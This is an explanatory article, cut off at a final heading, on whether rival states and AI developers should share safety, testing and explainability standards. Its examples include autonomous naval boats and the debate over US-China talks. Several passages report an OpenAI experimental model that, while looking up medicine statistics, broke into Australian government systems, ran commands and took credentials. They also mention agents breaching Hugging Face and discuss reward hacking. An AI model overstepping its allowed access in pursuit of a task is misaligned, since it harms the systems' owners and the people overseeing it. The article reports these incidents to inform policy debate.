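# Shared AI safety and testing standards between rival nations and developers

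## What explainability, verification and validation mean

Shared AI safety and testing standards are written procedures, measures or thresholds that rival states or companies agree in common and each apply to their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They can cover how a developer explains a system's outputs, how it tests the system, and other safety practices, such as reviews before release, limits on access and incident reports. Rivals compete over AI and keep much of what they do with it secret, but one side's unreliable system can harm people on the other.

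A navy's uncrewed boat patrolling a busy strait has to keep clear of freighters, fishing boats and a rival's warships. Navies are buying such boats now. In 2026 the US Navy picked seven companies to compete for its Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel contract, as Barrett reported in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026). Before anyone trusts a boat like this, somebody has to be able to explain its decisions, verify its software and validate the whole vessel, which are three different jobs.

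### One boat, explained and tested

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why an AI system produced an output. If the boat turns right to avoid a freighter, for example, an officer ashore may want to know why. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to generate such an account for a collision-avoidance planner. The planner scores each possible course by adding up seven penalties, including those for collision risk, breaches of the traffic rules and departures from the planned speed, and selects the course with the lowest total. The explanation compares the chosen course with one the officer might have expected, identifies the penalty on which the chosen course has the largest advantage, and describes it in a sentence, for instance about how close the two vessels would pass. Four experienced ship's officers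 tried it and found it useful for understanding the planner, though it added to their workload. One of them hardly looked at the explanation in a simple encounter because the plotted course made the reason obvious.

The account is accurate because the planner's reasons already exist as a list of named costs. A neural network has no such list, and its behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted during training. Interpretability research studies how a model computes its outputs internally. How far explanations of such models can be trusted remains in dispute.

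Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. For the boat, an obvious specification is the COLREGs, the international collision regulations of 1972. They sort encounters between two powered vessels into crossing, head-on and overtaking. A "give-way" vessel must alter course noticeably, and a "stand-on" vessel must hold its course and speed. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) expresses the give-way duties in a formal logic. Roughly, whenever an encounter has lasted a set time, the boat must turn by a set angle within a fixed period and be off the collision path within twice that period. A computer can check any simulated voyage against such a rule and calculate the margin by which the boat kept or broke it.

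Müller's group trained a controller in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards, and then tested it on 10,000 random encounters. Where the rules imposed a duty, the controller complied 78.3% of the time. Compliance fell to 35.9% on another 10,000 encounters that a search program had devised to provoke violations, even though the other vessel followed the rules. The random set served as a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases scored the same way for every system so that people can compare results. The second set is close to red teaming, which is testing by simulated attack. A human red team would probably go further and jam the boat's satellite navigation or feed its radar false echoes.

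Validation means checking that a system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. A boat can pass verification and still fail validation. In one of the crowded encounters that Jose and colleagues staged, three of the four officers rejected the planner's proposal. They wanted to communicate with the other ships, which the specification did not provide for, and then make a manoeuvre that breaks one of the collision rules.

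Checking components separately does not show how they will behave together. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US naval test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a different drone boat had suddenly accelerated under tow and capsized the support boat. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Testing either piece of software against its own specification could easily miss a communication fault like this.

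Validation also depends on the boat's operating conditions, the range of inputs and circumstances for which it is meant to work and for which its test results hold. Conditions on real water are harsher than in simulation. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how disturbances such as waves moved small test vessels, fed the measurements into a simulator, and used the result to monitor in real time whether an encounter called for evasive action. Where data are scarce, the method treats the most extreme disturbances observed in the experiments as the limits of what can occur, so its guarantee does not cover heavier seas.

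Test and evaluation means the trials and measurements that supply evidence for verification and validation. Armed forces have offices dedicated to it, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out American procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Developers can then assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the boat, the top claim might be that it will avoid other vessels in this strait, by day, in moderate seas. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence. Simulations could show that the controller follows the rules, sea trials that the sensors detect small wooden craft, and drills that an operator can stop the boat when the link is poor. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims, or can object that the safety case does not cover the planned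 use, for example if the navy intends to sail at night.

### Two meanings of "verification"

Arms-control specialists use the word "verification" differently, to mean finding out whether a state keeps an agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes this conflict and uses the word broadly, for technical procedures that certify claims about AI systems and related resources, including checks on agreements between states. It is clearer to keep "verification" for the engineers' activity and call the arms-control activity "compliance checking".

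If two navies agree to test every uncrewed boat against the collision rules before it sails, each navy's engineers verify their own boats by running them through simulated encounters. The other navy checks compliance by trying to learn whether those tests took place and whether the boat now at sea carries the software that passed. The engineers have the code and every reason to look for faults, whereas the foreign inspectors have no code, limited access, and a host who would rather they learned little. Success at one task does not ensure success at the other. A state may verify its boats very well and let nobody watch, while a cap on the number of boats might be fairly easy to inspect but has no bearing on whether any of them steers properly.

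### Why learned systems are harder to check

An ordinary autopilot runs on instructions that people wrote. If it turns the wrong way, an engineer can usually trace the error to particular lines of code and fix them. A controller that has learned from examples has no such lines, and often nobody can fully specify what it should do.

The collision rules are incomplete. They cover pairs of vessels, so a boat that meets two others at once can face contradictory duties. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, give the example of a vessel that must hold its course for a ship overtaking it but also turn right for a ship crossing its path. The rules put avoiding a collision first but don't specify which duty should yield. They are also loosely worded. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive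 Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that phrases such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. Lercher and colleagues propose that regulators rank the concerns behind the rules, leaving some unranked, and that software derive each vessel's duties from the ranking. In seven test encounters with up to four vessels, they showed that every breach of a rule was either unavoidable or forced by a conflicting duty that did not rank lower. The ranking settles some of what the rules leave open, though somebody still has to decide on it. Far more is left open for a general-purpose chatbot, because no document sets out the correct response to every possible request.

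A controller's behaviour also depends on the examples it is trained on. Müller and colleagues trained further controllers with the same learning method and settings, but on encounters that the search program kept devising to make them fail. Compliance rose from 78.3% to about 90% in the random encounters and from 35.9% to over 70% in the hostile set, but the boat reached its destination on around 45% of random trips, down from 75%. No programmer wrote either change into the controller. Both came from the different training examples, so a tester who reads only the training program will learn little about how the boat will behave.

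The same figures show why updates cause trouble. Retraining improved the controller in one respect and made it worse in another, so test results for the old version cannot be assumed to hold for the new one. Testers have to repeat the old trials and add new ones, and it is statistically hard to determine how many are enough. An expert group that included Americans and Chinese reached a similar view in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The group met for nearly two years in a Track 2 dialogue, meaning talks between experts and former officials who do not negotiate for their governments. Its 22 recommended practices include continual testing, test data from conditions as close as possible to real deployment, and a fresh search for hazards before a system moves to a new setting.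 The Pentagon's test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

### The rivals and their standards

Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China, whose governments reopened official talks on AI risk at the Trump–Xi meeting of 2026, according to Brookings. Russia appears mainly as a military power. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed to Russian trials of uncrewed and possibly autonomous weapons in Syria, and to plans for Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone able to navigate by itself. Companies also compete, both between the two countries and within each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, build or try to build frontier models,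 the most capable general-purpose models of their time. All these parties have sensitive uses, meaning military, intelligence or commercial applications whose details they will not disclose. For the boat, those details could include its patrol area, its sensors, or the sea state in which it stops working.

A standard need not involve any of that. It is a written procedure, measure or threshold, produced by an international organisation, a national agency, an industry association or sometimes a single firm whose practice others copy. The collision regulations are a binding example that rival navies already share. A newer, voluntary example comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships that took effect on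 1 July 2026. After states have tried it out, the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. The code covers only cargo ships, so it does not apply to the naval boat. For AI in general, the United States has a risk management framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology, and China has one from its Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance.

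Standards of this sort can matter long before they become law, and even if they never do. Buyers write them into contracts, and insurers and courts may treat them as a measure of reasonable care. Trade rules can also give them force. Bucknall and colleagues note that a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. A standard also defines what a reported figure measures. The controller that complied in 78.3% of random encounters scores 95.7% if the count includes encounters in which the rules never required it to do anything. Unless two navies first agree how to count, they could report the same figure in good faith for boats that perform quite differently.

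Opinion is divided on whether rivals should agree on such things at all. Some favour sharing widely, because they believe common definitions, joint research and common test methods reduce accidents that endanger everyone. Imbrie and Kania argued in this direction in their CSET brief *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, while admitting that a competitor might field better weapons as a result. Others oppose helping a rival, because much safety technology is dual-use, meaning it can both prevent harm and make weapons or products more effective. For this reason, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favours limiting talks with China to non-technical matters such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. A third position is to share only methods, so that rivals develop common procedures and ways of checking claims while each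 keeps its models, data and sensitive uses to itself. Bucknall and colleagues supply much of the groundwork for this position.

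## The case for common standards between rivals

Supporters of wide sharing between rivals start from the premise that one country's accident can become another's emergency. A companion article to Imbrie and Kania's brief, published by CSET, opens with a scenario in which Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon drone strays into another state's territorial waters. A navy finds the drone but cannot tell whether the navigation software failed or Moscow sent it on purpose. Militaries tend to assume the worst of one another, so the navy may well treat a malfunction as an attack.

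Imbrie and Kania worry that armed forces may rush out systems that are "unsafe, untested, or unreliable" to get ahead of a competitor, although bureaucracy and the difficulty of testing slow them down somewhat. They also expect trouble when the systems of different countries meet. Suppose one navy's patrol boat closes in on any vessel that changes course suddenly, and another navy's boat changes course whenever a vessel closes in. Each behaves sensibly in its own trials, but together they produce a chase that nobody ordered, and officers on both sides have a few minutes to decide what it means.

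Under the proposals, American, Chinese and Russian experts would first agree on definitions, then review published research together and work jointly on narrow topics, such as standards for verifying and validating autonomous vehicles. Track 2 talks, and "Track 1.5" talks that add some officials, would cover technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers intended. Industry and government would develop common test methods, which militaries might later discuss. If these steps went well, the three countries could exchange research on failsafe mechanisms, much as the United States once offered to share its locks for nuclear weapons. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, says the brief also suggests reviving for AI the idea behind the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members make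 unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Imbrie and Kania want every exchange to be reciprocal, with precautions against spying and unwanted transfers of technology.

### The argument step by step

Without the military detail, the reasoning is short:

1. A rival's AI system can fail in a way that harms you.
2. You cannot prevent such failures alone, because you do not build, test or operate the system.
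3. A shared standard makes them less likely.
4. You therefore gain from the standard, even if the rival gains too.

The case for common standards depends mostly on the claim that a standard makes failures less likely. That is true only if the rival follows the standard, the standard requires something the rival would not have done anyway, and the tests catch the failures that matter. The collision-avoidance controller that Müller and colleagues trained did far worse in hostile encounters than in random ones, so two navies that agreed to test only on random encounters could both approve boats with the same serious weakness.

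A lower failure rate does not guarantee fewer accidents. If a standard halves the chance of failure on each voyage, but the rival then trusts its boats enough to send out three times as many, the expected number of accidents rises by 50%.

The conclusion also holds only if the accidents avoided would have harmed you more than whatever a better-equipped rival can now do to you on purpose, a comparison the four steps leave out. Imbrie and Kania acknowledge this trade-off but do not try to settle it. They also set aside how much different countries care about safety and reliability when they field weapons. Without knowing that, it is hard to say how far a common standard would change anyone's behaviour. The support for the claim comes largely from Cold War precedents. CNAS (2021), for example, cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as one way Washington and Moscow tried to avoid miscalculation.

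### A failure that crossed a border

The evidence for the first step is better. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, meant only for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It then found a way into non-public parts of a statistics service that the federal agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's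 medical records.

OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach late, and Australia learned of it even later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on correspondence released to parliament, dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past runs that began after the company's agents breached the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs on 10 September, and staff picked up the message almost 36 hours later.

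The review also found activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI notified the last of them on 24 September (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that he was extremely concerned and that the company had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and described the episode as "a new kind of cyber incident".

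A failure in one country can reach another without anyone intending it. It is less clear whether Australia could have prevented this one on its own. The weakness was in Services Australia's own server, and the agency could have fixed it if it had known about it. But the agency could not restrict the internet access of a model being trained at an American company, or search that company's logs. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, wider monitoring and controls that block live internet access. A common standard could have required all of these beforehand.

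A common standard could also have set a deadline for telling the victim about the intrusion. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, favours a deadline of about 72 hours. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the victim after its security team recorded the intrusion.

### Why each side would want explanations

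Commanders have a selfish reason to want explainable systems. An officer who cannot find out why a system recommends something has to follow the recommendation blindly or ignore it, and either habit will eventually cause harm. Rivals benefit from explainable systems too. If a warning system mistakes a fishing fleet for a landing force, both countries are better off when the officer on duty can see what set off the alarm.

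Explanations also help to find the cause of an accident. OpenAI could work out what its model had been looking for in the Medicare service, and so what to change. An operator who cannot trace a failure cannot fix it with confidence, and can tell a neighbour little about whether it will happen again.

The most distinctive reason for rivals to share standards is to help them tell a malfunction from a hostile act. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published by a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may more and more often mistake a malfunction for "hostile intent". The more an AI system does without people, and the less anyone can see of its workings, the harder it may be to tell the two apart, and that doubt could be destabilising in a crisis.

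The Australian incident would have been hard to judge if it had happened between enemies. Someone examining only the server would have seen that an unknown party had found a security hole, run commands before dawn and taken internal files and credentials, much as a spy would. The innocent explanation was an assignment about skin medicines, and the record of it was in California.

OpenAI's account also changed. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that a review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Australia, a friendly country, could attribute the change to an unfinished investigation. A rival government might conclude that the first account was a lie. A standard agreed in advance, setting out which records to keep and which to hand over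 after an incident, would make such an account more credible, but only if the other side had some reason to believe the records were genuine.

### Why each side would want verification and validation

Each navy already has reason to want its own boats to work, but common verification also helps it deal with its rival's boats. If both navies check their software against the same formal version of the collision rules, each can predict roughly what a foreign boat will do in a crossing or an overtaking without seeing its code. Engineers can then simulate encounters with a rule-following foreign vessel, since they will never get to test the real one. Such simulations could reveal faults like the chase between the two patrol boats.

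Common validation standards would also cover the conditions in which systems are used. Two militaries could agree that any system that selects targets must undergo trials with civilians present or with its communications jammed, and each side could run the trials on its own ranges. Gupta explains that shared testing could help judge whether systems adequately distinguish military from civilian targets and how far to trust their results.

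Gupta also mentions how each government weighs false positives against false negatives. One force may set its warning system to catch every real attack and accept frequent false alarms, while another accepts a higher risk of missing an attack so that it has fewer false alarms. A general who assumes that the other side's system works like his own will misjudge how easily it can be set off, even though neither setting is a defect.

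Companies also have a commercial reason to want common standards. A firm that sells in both markets would rather pass one reliability test than two, and its foreign customers would know what the result meant.

### Advocates in China and the United States

Chinese and American advocates have sometimes made the case together. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led 15 months of Track 2 talks on military AI. They then called for common norms in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020).

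Xiao, writing in May 2026, shortly before President Trump's visit to China, stresses cyberattacks and biological misuse more than weapons that go astray. Xiao proposes more talks between experts, better channels for communicating about major incidents, joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Xiao also asks Washington to stop treating China only as a strategic rival in AI. Imbrie and Kania instead take the rivalry as given and look for measures that could work within it, so an American official who distrusts Beijing would find their version easier to accept.

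Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States and China "don't need shared laws or aligned regulations" to cooperate on technical safety. In a *China Daily* article summarised by ITIF, he proposes joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, which he expects to prevent accidents, reduce duplicated work and maintain trust in advanced systems.

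These measures differ in how much they reveal to a rival. Promptly reporting that a model has broken into a hospital's computers helps the hospital protect itself and reveals little about how to build a better model. Joint research on reliability may reveal a good deal. The mutual-harm argument is therefore strongest for incident reporting.

### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Common standards would be easier to write if the United States and China already had the same concerns. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, draft laws, technical standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. The study left out international declarations to focus on what each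 country tells its own people.

Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line, picked out 430 passages and sorted each by the risk or governance method it discussed. They rated the overlap on a topic as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also notable differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to differing views. Two researchers rated each topic independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not calculate how often the raters agreed, so the ratings are informed judgements more than measurements.

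| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; biased or discriminatory outputs; models that are hard to interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
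| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Reliability, which here means performing as required under expected conditions, looks like the best starting point for a shared test. Explainability is less promising. Both countries call it important, but the Chinese documents mostly describe opacity as an inherent problem of AI systems, while the American ones express more optimism about using explanations to govern AI.

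The United States and China agree that models need evaluation, but they differ over what to look for. American documents stress whether a model makes it easier to build biological or chemical weapons. A Chinese benchmark included hazardous chemicals, but at first as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The two countries' documents also overlap only weakly on information disclosure, which complicates any plan that relies on rivals reporting incidents to each other.

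The American half of the comparison is now partly out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. GCSP points to newer signs of convergence. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. In China, a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia requires tests for extreme risks before release. Both provide for scrutiny before release, but American and Chinese testers would not necessarily run the same tests or accept each other's results.

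Siddiqui and colleagues propose two sets of talks. One, perhaps within the International Organization for Standardization, would cover technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, mostly limited to the safety of commercial products. In the other, the two governments would discuss capabilities that affect national security, starting with which dangers to test for and what level of danger should count as a red line.

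## The case against helping a rival make AI safer

Opponents of sharing mostly accept that a rival's AI accidents can harm other countries, but they doubt that helping the rival is a good way to prevent them. Some argue that safety techniques make weapons and products more useful. Others argue that exchanges leak secrets, or that staying ahead matters more than any standard. A group of safety engineers objects that the standards on offer are too weak. Few of these critics oppose all contact with China, and several recommend limited talks.

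### Safer systems are more useful

RAND's January 2025 commentary describes how safety work can strengthen a rival. Some techniques are directly dual-use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and it works equally well whether the raters reward respect for freedom or loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. A rival can also repurpose safety tools. For example, a test of how well a model assists with cyberattacks could help train a model to carry them out.

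Safety research can also produce insights that help developers build stronger models. Researchers study interpretability largely to check whether models are safe, but in a few cases their findings have inspired more efficient designs. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions interpretability work that seems to have helped models handle longer texts. More efficient designs are no safer, and they would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips because of American export controls.

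A safety technique could increase the danger even if it had no other use. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", and notes that American officials withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan out of a similar fear. China might put AI into more weapons and critical infrastructure if it trusted the technology more, which would make it a stronger competitor. If those systems were only slightly safer than before, they could also start a military crisis or cause an accident that affected other countries.

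An obvious reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. It therefore suggests topics that give away little technical detail:

- risk management frameworks, including "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain precautions if its models reach a certain level of capability;
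- red lines for dangerous capabilities and behaviour;
- lessons from setting up and running a government safety institute;
- incident reporting, on which the United States could learn from China, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

RAND concedes that some of these topics could have the seatbelt effect too. It still favours contact, because experts who already know each other will find it easier to cooperate later if they need to.

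The best answer to the dual-use argument is to compare how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. Sheehan (2026) suggests in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where technical exchange seems too risky, he would discuss general approaches to testing instead. He also expects some future advances in safety to come from China.

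Sheehan's percentages are illustrative, and there is no common scale for safety and capability. They also leave out the seatbelt effect. If the rival used the system a third more often because it was more reliable, the extra use would cancel out a 25% fall in the failure rate. His argument answers the fear of handing over capabilities well, but it answers the fear that a rival will take more risks less well. Neither he nor RAND offers data on how much more a country uses AI once it becomes more reliable.

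A rival's technology can also help the other side's companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked the attempt, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face benefited from the Chinese model's capability, though, not from a shared safety method.

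### Leaks, spying and deception

Guest and Williams distinguish two kinds of leak that Track 2 talks could cause. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build more dangerous systems. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a rival learns how capable a country's systems are, against its government's wishes. A participant might disclose this deliberately to build trust, or reveal it by accident while describing what a company is investing in. The rival could then prepare for the country's strengths, exploit its weaknesses, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain.

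Other critics fear theft more than careless talk. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recall a 2006 agreement that made the American company Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor central to China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They expect Beijing to treat AI safety the same way, by helping to write rules that hold American firms back, breaking those rules itself, and then demanding concessions in return for complying.

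Some members of Congress share this suspicion. Two committee chairmen call American universities "soft targets" for China in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar, Chairman Grassley Alert NASA, FBI to CCP-Linked Research Collaboration* (2026). In September 2025 the House passed a defence bill with an amendment that, according to the Select Committee, would deny federal science funding to researchers who work with certain entities controlled by a foreign adversary. Such a rule could also deter academics from joint work on AI safety.

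*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, focuses on the risk of cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while countries that complied held back. R Street expects cheating on AI to be even harder to detect, because AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage for inspectors to measure. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that he thinks China would probably break any agreement limiting its AI if nobody could check its compliance.

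Careful choice of topics reduces the risk of leaks. Guest and Williams's recommendations include sharing lessons from outside audits of models, and sharing methods for keeping AI systems safe when they interact. The latter would suit two navies whose boats might provoke each other. Guest and Williams do not consider whether attending the talks exposes participants to spying. The Westinghouse case is a stronger warning about joint projects than about written standards, because a company that helps build a reactor has to reveal far more than a navy that agrees on how to count breaches of the collision rules.

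Talks also let Americans learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, wants talks for this reason. She asked whether Americans really wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may reassure Americans who fear losing out from an exchange, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

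The best reply to the concern about cheating is to ask for no promises. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country adopts the practices it finds useful, whatever the other does. A navy would gain little by secretly dropping a test that it runs to keep its own boats afloat. Brookings proposes a similar exchange of best practices with no bargaining, and R Street itself supports dialogue and voluntary norms. R Street's historical examples are evidence against binding limits, which require the honest party to give something up. Even under a voluntary standard, a government could report false test results to make its systems look more reliable than they are.

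### The race to stay ahead

Many American officials think the greatest danger is that China will build better AI. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this the technology's "biggest risk", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article on Senator Jim Banks' website. Bessent also said China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. Banks said the United States must not lose the race to its "biggest adversary".

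Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even a six-day lead matters. Americans could use a new model in that time to find and repair weaknesses in their software, whereas China could use the same six days to exploit them. President Trump has applied similar reasoning to domestic rules. Less than two weeks before signing his order on early government access to frontier models, he postponed a similar one because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

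McGuire argues that a larger American lead in AI would make a safety agreement with China more likely, because China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. As evidence, he cites the official talks of 2024, to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind and that leading models double in capability every four months, which would make the American lead roughly fourfold. He recommends tighter export controls to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, alongside talks confined to safety.

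Chinese officials and media see the same combination of controls and safety talks as a threat. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also for continued restrictions on China's access to chips. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that in response China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" and the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's remarks as "packed with containment provisions". Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

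The suspicion has some basis. McGuire openly pairs safety talks with "maximum pressure". The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on China ask for the American safety institute to help confront the threat from China's AI (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). A Chinese laboratory that compared test methods with the institute might reasonably wonder how the institute would use the results. Standards can also favour incumbents even when nobody intends it. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily carry out the extensive testing that OpenAI and Anthropic propose.

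Even so, some officials who want to win the race accept rules that do not slow it. Bessent has proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In November 2026 he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Before the May summit, McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons would probably remain the only military field in which both countries gave up the advantages of AI. The new agreement is broader as described, but it came with no announced way of checking compliance.

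American legislators are also divided. Seventeen senators have asked for a formal agreement that would include standards for testing frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026) renews the call for common work on testing and incident reporting in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet. Brookings and McGuire both want to keep export controls off the agenda. That would stop either side from trading safety for chips, but it would not persuade Beijing that the two are unconnected.

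### Standards that are too weak

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to the content of AI safety standards. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and argue that fear of an arms race with China has lowered the level of safety required of military AI.

Their argument depends on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He held that in a democracy, engineers should estimate risks, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

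Engineers can then write the threshold into a requirement. On one widely used scale, a safety function at the lowest level may fail in 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and at the highest level in no more than 0.01%. The first collision-avoidance controller that Müller and colleagues trained failed in its duty in 21.7% of the random encounters where it had one. That would miss even the lowest level, though the comparison is rough because a broken rule does not always cause a collision.

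Nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own methods and changed the meaning of established terms. A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a threshold set beforehand, but they complain that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set the threshold. They also object to general tests of a model's capabilities. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and a good score on puzzles does not show that a model can safely help select military targets.

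Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame the developers of these methods, but also criticise security agencies for adopting them. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, chose capability tests over traditional safety practice. Its work ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. Officials may then approve systems that look safe but have flaws enemies can exploit. Because military standards influence civilian ones, the damage could spread to areas such as energy and policing.

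They would instead have legislatures, courts and civil society decide how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths. Developers would have to show that each system meets that threshold in its intended use. Armed forces would keep their existing safety standards and process of testing, verification and validation, and would have to comply with the laws of war.

Khlaaf and Myers West do not discuss common standards with China, but their argument suggests that two governments in a hurry could agree on a low threshold, and that their agreement would make it look respectable.

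The main difficulty with Khlaaf and Myers West's remedy is time. They admit that setting thresholds can take years or decades, and armed forces are already using AI. In the meantime, rivals could agree on how to measure failure rates without declaring any rate acceptable, which would give legislatures better evidence for setting thresholds later. Tests tied to one use can also miss what a general-purpose model might do. The OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service was looking up spending on skin medicines, and a safety case for that task could easily have overlooked hacking. That incident makes it harder to maintain, as Khlaaf and Myers West do, that fears of autonomous harm are speculative, but their argument about who should set the thresholds does not depend on that claim.

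### Which forms of sharing each objection covers

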